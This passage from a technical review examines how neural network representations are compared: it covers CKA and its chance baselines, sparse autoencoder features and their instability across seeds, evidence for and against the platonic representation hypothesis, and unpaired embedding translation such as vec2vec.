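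This protection requires the features to be uncorrelated. The shape network and the colour network had no features in common, but they scored highly when shape and colour were strongly correlated.

Much weaker correlations can have a large effect if they are widespread. Suppose that every feature is slightly more active on cluttered images, which gives every pair of features a correlation of 0.1:

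$$z_i=\sqrt{0.1}\,g+\sqrt{0.9}\,e_i$$

Here $g$ is the clutter in the image and each $e_i$ is independent of everything else. Clutter explains only about 10% of the variance in a network's activations, but all of it lies along one direction. In a network with 100 neurons, the remaining 90% is spread over about 100 directions. CKA depends on squared variances, so the clutter direction accounts for nearly half of the score's denominator. Repeating the calculation above for networks with 1,000 features each gives:

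| Neurons in each network | No shared features | All features shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

CKA now hardly distinguishes networks that share all their features from networks that share none. Two wide networks with no features in common even score higher than two narrow ones with identical features. Compression still lowers the score in this example, but a score above zero is no longer evidence of a shared feature. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real features occur together, but expect their qualitative conclusions to hold anyway.

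### Comparing recovered features

If overlapping directions are the problem, one remedy is to recover the features first and compare those. Longon and colleagues tried this on their pairs of toy networks with 64 sparse features. They trained an SAE on each network's activations. They then measured similarity with soft matching, which averages the correlation between matched neurons, and repeated the measurement with SAE features in place of neurons.

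The score rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It came close to 1 for the networks with 32 neurons, which had both learned nearly all the features. The score fell for networks with 8 neurons, probably because the two networks had learned few features in common.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. They used linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's, either directly or from recovered features. Direct predictions got worse as the networks became more compressed. Predictions from features recovered with access to the true values stayed nearly perfect above the compressed-sensing threshold. SAEs given only the activations, as they would be in a real network, did almost as well in that range.

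The results for full-sized networks are less clear. Longon and colleagues trained two copies each of ResNet50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet from different seeds. SAE features raised the soft matching score in the transformer's middle and deep layers and in ResNet50's deep layer, but lowered it in ResNet50's middle layer. They suggest that this middle layer encodes simpler features that were already fairly well separated, so the SAE's errors lowered the score more than any further separation raised it.

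Linear regression also gave mixed results. One network's SAE features generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. SAE features also improved predictions of brain responses to photographs, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer in one person, with similar patterns in three others. But predicting one network's SAE features from the other's usually worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons. Predicting features from features should have been easiest if the SAEs had recovered the same features from both networks. Longon and colleagues attribute the weaker result to accumulated reconstruction errors and redundant SAE features.

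Liu and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained image encoders. In most cases, SAE features from one layer predicted the other layer's activations better than the raw activations did. This is weaker evidence of hidden shared features than it appears, because they trained the two SAEs together, each to reconstruct both networks' activations. This training encouraged the result that the experiment measured. The SAEs also had twice as many features as the layer had neurons and applied a nonlinear function, which can help a regression even without superposition. Longon and colleagues used SAEs with random weights to control for this advantage.

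### One dictionary for several language models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single dictionary of features on four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to be the same feature in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. Its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as the best-matched features of separate SAEs.

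Joint training creates some of this agreement. For half of the training steps, a vote across the four models determined which features were active, so all four had the same active features. Ognev and colleagues therefore also had each model select 128 features independently for each piece of text. On average, 59 of the 128 features were the same in all four models, and the median correlation between models was about 0.79.

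They then froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for a model that had not been used to build it. When they left out each of the four models in turn, the frozen dictionary explained about 98% as much variance as the left-out model's own SAE. This is better evidence of common features because the dictionary could not adapt to the new model, although the new encoder could.

The models did not necessarily use these features in the same way. Scores for each feature's input-side and output-side roles correlated only moderately across models, at 0.52 and 0.48. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the features' functions match only partly.

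### SAEs that disagree about the same network

A more basic problem with comparing features from separate SAEs is that two SAEs can learn different features even from the same activations, where the network cannot be the reason. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs for the small language model Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight, and many of those still had clear interpretations.

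If researchers trained one such SAE on each of two identical networks, the networks would therefore appear to share only 42% of their features. The overlap between two different networks is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same network.

That baseline depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on one layer of GPT-2, each with the same number of candidate features. A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty discourages large total activity, a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature.

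| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At similar levels of sparsity, the most repeatable SAE explained the least variance. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable. ReLU SAEs are not always this repeatable either. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that in the image encoder CLIP ViT-B/16, matched features from ReLU SAEs with different seeds had a mean cosine similarity of 0.525, and their activations had a mean correlation of 0.42.

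Although there are many unstable features, they may matter less than the stable ones. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. They also pooled features from several runs and built new SAEs from the most repeatable ones. These SAEs explained nearly as much variance as the originals. Comparing networks with SAEs of this kind should reduce the disagreement due to seeds, but nobody appears to have tried it yet.

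Two features with matching directions may also have different effects, because they may be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP by removing a feature, separately removing its match from another seed's SAE, and comparing the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. Across three combinations of encoder, layer and SAE size, between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed. No pairs passed in controls with random directions or shuffled matches. The matches are therefore better than chance, but in some settings most of them are not close enough to treat as the same feature.

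### Similarity scores on SAE features

Two networks have different activation spaces, so the cosine between a feature direction in one and a feature direction in the other is meaningless. Some researchers have therefore returned to scores that ignore rotation. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) pairs SAE features whose activations correlate across two models, then uses SVCCA and RSA to compare how the paired decoder directions are arranged in each model.

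Lan and colleagues compared paired features from one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairings. Before computing the scores, they removed features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, as well as pairs that did not share a keyword among their most activating tokens. These and other filters typically left about 20% of the pairs. The high SVCCA score therefore applies to a selected minority of features and does not show that the models share most of their features.

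The seed problem affects these scores too. Two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-70m had an average SVCCA of only 0.376, lower than the score between the two Gemma models. Lan and colleagues trained those SAEs on far less text than was used for the publicly available ones. Two SAEs for a tiny one-layer model reached 0.94. SAE quality can therefore affect the score as much as changing the network does.

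When feature directions have length 1, the distance between two of them depends only on how much they overlap, so RSA with rank correlation, which Lan and colleagues used, compares the off-diagonal entries of $G_a$ and $G_b$ for the paired features. The pairing step determines which features count as shared, and RSA measures whether the two models overlap those features in the same way. An RSA of 0.195 means that the overlaps are related but mostly different. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that networks arrange shared features differently, but it also suggests that the arrangements are not fully independent. Their formula for random directions therefore probably overstates how far superposition lowers the scores of real networks.

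## What the evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis shows

Most of the comparisons so far involve networks that do similar jobs, such as two image classifiers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed much more broadly that networks with different architectures, training objectives and even kinds of data are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects on a wall. Images and text are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that larger models trained on more data recover more of the world that produced them.

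Huh and colleagues characterise a representation by its Gram matrix, which they call its kernel. The hypothesis is therefore about representational geometry, not about whether converging networks also share latent features or respond to the same input properties.

### Measuring agreement between images and text

A vision model and a language model cannot take the same inputs, so Huh and colleagues gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave the language models the images' captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of various sizes, including DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

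Their main score was the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mKNN). If $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in one representation, and $N_k^Y(i)$ is the same for the other, then

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

They used $k=10$, computed the score for every pair of layers and reported the highest.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models. CLIP had the highest agreement, as expected from its training on captions. Its agreement fell somewhat after further training on image classification.

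The scores were low. The highest was about 0.16, so the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to be explained.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares 78 vision models with each other on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had more similar representations. But most of the 78 were small networks, each trained on a different set of images, many of them synthetic. The weaker models may therefore have differed because of their training data rather than their performance.

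Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict, because it depends on exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They also tried CKNNA, a version of CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. The trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. The paper's main evidence therefore concerns which inputs are close together rather than the whole geometry.

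### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect representations to converge. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a model that can do many tasks. This is the idea behind contravariance theory. Larger models are also more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. Deep networks tend to favour simple solutions, which further narrows the range of likely representations.

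They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. This world consists of a series of discrete events. Each kind of data, such as images or text, shows every event in exactly one way, and no two events look the same. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are observations of events $a$ and $b$, the best representation $f$ satisfies

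$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}+c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the events occur together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is their pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. It depends on the events and not on whether the network sees or reads about them. The image network and the text network therefore have the same Gram matrix up to a constant. Centring removes the constant, so CKA between them is 1.

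A test with colours gave some support to this idea. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs, and separately by the distances between colour words in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

Real images and captions do not meet the proof's main condition, because a caption leaves out most of what is in an image and could describe many different images. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that alignment can only go as high as the amount of information the two kinds of data share allows. Alignment rose when they used longer, more detailed captions.

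### How similar unrelated networks look

The null baseline for mKNN is $k/(n-1)$, since a random set of $k$ neighbours includes each of the other $n-1$ inputs with that probability. The baseline for CKA can be much higher.

Suppose that two layers each have $d$ neurons, and that all their activations for $n$ inputs are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. The calculation is the same as for random feature directions under superposition, with inputs in place of features, so chance CKA is about

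$$\frac{d}{n+d+1}$$

| Neurons | Inputs | Linear CKA between unrelated layers |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,024 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 8,192 | 1,024 | 0.89 |

More capable language models usually have wider layers, so chance alone can make CKA rise with capability when the number of inputs stays the same.

The formula assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. Real activations vary mostly along a few, which lowers the baseline. To see by how much, keep one network's activations as they are and shuffle the rows of the other, so that each image is paired with a random caption. If $K$ and $L$ are the two centred Gram matrices, their inner product averages $\mathrm{tr}(K)\,\mathrm{tr}(L)/(n-1)$ over all possible shuffles. Average CKA is then exactly

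$$\frac{\sqrt{D_XD_Y}}{n-1},\qquad D_X=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components of $X$. $D_X$ is the effective number of dimensions, and $D_Y$ is the same for $Y$. For the Gaussian example with 1,024 neurons and 1,024 inputs, both are about 512, which again gives 0.50. If each layer effectively used only 50 dimensions, chance CKA would be 0.05, however many neurons it had. The baseline therefore has to be measured for the networks being compared.

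Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that uncorrected CKA can be high even when the data being compared are unrelated. They compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. CKA was still high when they replaced the recordings with random numbers. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures barely lowered CKA for one type of brain scan and made no difference for the other.

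Much of the problem comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each input's inner product with itself. These entries are large and positive in every network, so they make any two Gram matrices look alike. Debiased CKA corrects for this, and in Murphy and colleagues' tests it was zero for the random and shuffled data. For the correctly matched data, it was slightly positive with functional MRI and zero with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields.

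### Choosing the best of many layer pairs

Reporting the highest score over all pairs of layers also inflates similarity. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is usually well above the average. Deeper models have more pairs, so they can look more similar to any other model. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

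Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct both problems by shuffling. They shuffle the pairing of images and captions, using the same shuffle for every layer, then find the highest score over all pairs of layers as before. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score gets by chance. If $\tau$ is the value that only 5% of the results exceed, the calibrated score is

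$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

for any similarity score $s$ with a maximum of 1. For example, a best CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. A perfect match remains 1.

In simulations with unrelated random layers, the highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, but the calibrated score did not. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then choosing the highest score did not remove all the inflation, because that choice causes part of it.

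### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 1,024 image-caption pairs, with 204 pairings of a vision model and a language model. The ratio of neurons to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance similarity could vary a great deal between models. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language models' ranking by capability:

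| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

After calibration, CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The results for video and language models were similar. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability, while mKNN showed one for the larger video models.

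Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They also found no alignment after calibration when they used CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends mainly on the distances between close neighbours. The models therefore seem to agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are.

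This is a serious problem for claims of convergence based on raw CKA or Procrustes distance, but less so for Huh and colleagues' original argument, which relied mainly on mKNN. It also does not rule out convergence in the wider geometry. Correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 remain, and Gröger and colleagues describe their result as a lack of calibrated evidence for global convergence. The 204 pairings also involve only 12 language models from three families, so they are far from 204 independent tests.

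### How local the shared neighbourhoods are

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are about 1% of the collection. In such a small collection, the ten nearest inputs may not be very close, and two models may choose the same ones because nothing better is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by searching for neighbours among up to 15 million images and captions. They compared DINOv2 with an OpenLLaMA model:

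| Images and captions searched | mKNN, 10 neighbours | mKNN, 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the decline is not an automatic result of searching more inputs. When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection as it grew, agreement between images and text stayed roughly constant.

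Two models can reach an mKNN of 0.16, the highest score that Huh and colleagues found, when they agree only on each input's topic. Suppose that both models sort 1,024 inputs into the same 16 topics of 64 inputs each, but arrange the inputs within each topic at random and independently. Each input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are a random ten of the other 63 in its topic, so mKNN is $10/63$, or about 0.16. With more inputs per topic, the score for ten neighbours would fall towards zero, while the score for the nearest 1% of inputs would stay at about 0.16.

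The real models probably agree on more than 16 topics. If they agreed only on 16, the score would have fallen to about 0.00001 with 15 million inputs, instead of the observed 0.008. A score of 0.008 would fit 12,000 groups of about 1,250 inputs each. But Koepke and colleagues report that most of the matches in their large collections were near-duplicates they had failed to remove, so even that number of groups may overstate the agreement.

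They also repeated the comparison between capability and alignment. With a million inputs and ten neighbours, better language models no longer had an advantage in alignment, but the advantage returned when they used 1% of the collection. On the original small collection, they tested 55 language models, many newer than those in the first study. Agreement with DINOv2 levelled off for the newer models when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the old trend partly continued on measures closer to text prediction. The vision models were fixed in this comparison, so it does not show what would happen if vision and language models improved together.

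Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models using ImageNet photographs with long, detailed captions. CKA between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of its value between different vision models, but RSA reached only 51% to 58%. Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 when the researchers kept only those three directions in each model, and 0.55 when they included all directions. The weaker directions were not just noise, because each model's agreement with its own full representation kept improving as the researchers added them.

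They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. The strongest support comes from the drop in large collections and the three dominant directions. The comparison within ImageNet classes is harder to interpret. RSA within single classes reached 77% to 85% of the value for vision models, a smaller gap than for all the photographs together. If the models disagreed mainly about fine details, one would expect a larger gap within classes.

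### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes a different objection to the claim that only local structure converges. mKNN compares which inputs are neighbours, while CKA compares numerical similarities across the whole collection. The two scores therefore differ in whether they measure local or global structure and in whether distances have to match. Either difference could explain why the mKNN trend survived calibration and the CKA trend did not.

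To separate these explanations, You and colleagues needed a score that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. The tree can be built by adding links from shortest to longest and skipping any that would join inputs already connected. Their score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

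The paper compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on the same 1,024 image-caption pairs, using the same kind of calibration. All 204 pairings shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model capability. The paper concludes that shared relations extend beyond local neighbourhoods.

However, the tree largely reflects local structure. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. The strong correlation between the tree score and mKNN across the 204 pairings (0.968) is therefore unsurprising. Much of the evidence for global agreement could come from the same close neighbours that mKNN already measures.

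You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. After putting the two models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the lengths of the link in the two models. Here $\tau$ sets how much mismatch the score tolerates.

| $\tau$ | Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
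|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Less than 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The local and global scores fell together, so requiring the distances to match had a much larger effect than changing the scale. The results were similar with a different definition of distance, with cosine similarity, and for 143 pairings of video and language models.

The last row is less dramatic than it seems, because a $\tau$ of 0.01 heavily penalises any mismatch of more than about 1%. The percentages in the table are roughly what one would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10% to 20%. Whether that counts as a shared geometry depends on the purpose. The advantage of more capable models also shrank as the distance requirement became stricter, which is stronger evidence against convergence. If models were converging on the same distances, the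 more capable ones should have kept their advantage under at least moderately strict requirements.

### Proofs of convergence

Supporters of the hypothesis have tried to specify when convergence should happen. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes the original claim as an observation and offers a theorem in its place. The theorem covers models that learn from positive pairs, which are pairs of inputs that training treats as related. It states that if two kinds of data show the same world, and their positive pairs connect the same states of that world, then the two training problems are the same problem in different coordinates, and their solutions are the same up to a rotation.

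This is a stronger conclusion than shared neighbours, because it implies equal distances, a CKA of 1 and the same linearly readable features. But the conditions are demanding, and text and images from the internet do not usually capture the same states of the world. The paper uses this mismatch to explain why language models align only partly with vision models. It also reports better alignment than language models with 70 billion parameters achieve, which suggests that the choice of training pairs matters as well as scale.

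*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also argues that language and vision models agree up to an approximate rotation, but in Jacobian space. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that describes how a function's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. Models could agree in this space even though others find weak agreement between their activations.

### Translating embeddings without matching texts

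The most striking evidence for shared geometry comes from models that all process text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that translates text embeddings from one model's space into another's. Stitching and Procrustes alignment need matching inputs, but vec2vec learns the translation from two sets of embeddings with no paired texts.

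The translation method from Jha and colleagues trains a small network in each direction between two models' embedding spaces, with several goals. A separate network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones in the target space. Translating an embedding there and back should return the original. Translation should also preserve the inner products between embeddings, which works only if the two models have similar geometries. When Jha and colleagues removed this last requirement for one pair of models, the share of correct matches fell from 91% to zero.

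Each vec2vec translator was trained on a million passages per model, with no passage in both sets. It then translated the embeddings of new passages, and each translation counted as correct if the closest of 8,192 real embeddings in the target space came from the same passage. The experiment used five text models. Three of them had started from the same pretrained model, BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation, so the informative pairs are those with different starting models. For those pairs, untranslated embeddings gave no correct matches, but vec2vec found between 82% and 100%.

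Performance was much worse further from the training data. On medical records, translations between the same pairs were correct between 1% and 60% of the time. Translations between the text models and CLIP, which was trained partly on images, were correct between 0% and 72% of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times for each pair and kept the best result.

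*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that a much simpler method works at least as well on the main test. The method groups each model's embeddings into about 20 clusters and matches the clusters by comparing the similarities between them. It then uses the matched clusters as reference points to find rough pairs of texts, fits a rotation to these pairs and refines it repeatedly. This took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and correctly matched between 96% and 100% of passages. The final map is an average of several rotations, so it is only approximately a rotation. Its success is good evidence that the models arrange texts in similar ways, because a rotation does not change the distances between embeddings.

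The match is still far from exact. Jha and colleagues report cosine similarities of up to 0.92 between translated and real embeddings, but much of this can come from a direction that all of a model's embeddings share. For example, vec2vec had a cosine of 0.83 when translating from the GTR model to the E5 model, but so did a baseline method that matched no passages correctly. Dar removed this effect by subtracting the mean embedding first. The average cosine for pairs with different starting models was then only 0.49 to 0.60.

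Because Dar also scaled every embedding to length 1, the average cosine after the best rotation would be exactly the Procrustes similarity. His figures therefore suggest a Procrustes similarity slightly above 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 is enough to pick out the right passage, since unrelated passages usually have cosines much closer to zero. But at that cosine, the translated embedding accounts for only about a quarter of the squared length of the real one. Matching can therefore be perfect even when much of each representation has no counterpart in the other.

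Jha and colleagues call their hypothesis the strong platonic representation hypothesis because they claim that one model's representations can be translated into another's without paired data. It is narrower in scope than the original hypothesis, covering only models trained with the same objective on the same kind of data.

### From shared neighbours to shared features

mKNN has the same blind spots as the other geometric scores. Rotating a representation does not change which inputs are neighbours, so a perfect score would say nothing about the tuning of individual neurons. The score also ignores any change to the distances that keeps each input's nearest neighbours the same.

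Correlated input properties can produce shared neighbours, just as they produce the mimic effect. A vision model might group photographs of lakes because they are blue, and a language model might group their captions because they contain the word "lake". Calibration cannot detect this, because shuffling shows only what happens when images and captions are unrelated.

Low agreement is equally hard to interpret. Networks J and K, the two pentagons from the discussion of superposition, encode the same five features, but their mKNN with two neighbours is 0. Superposition could therefore hide features that vision and language models share, including fine details that seem to disappear in large collections.

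Jha and colleagues tested for shared features more directly by checking whether translated embeddings could still identify the topic of a tweet or a disease in a medical record. They compared each embedding with the embeddings of possible labels. For tweets, translated embeddings identified the topic about as well as the target model's own embeddings. For medical records and models with different starting points, the ten closest labels included a correct disease for 9% to 36% of translated embeddings, compared with 76% to 100% of the target model's own. The result supports shared features for broad topics much better than for specific diseases, although the translator was trained on Wikipedia passages and search queries, and training it on medical text might narrow the gap.
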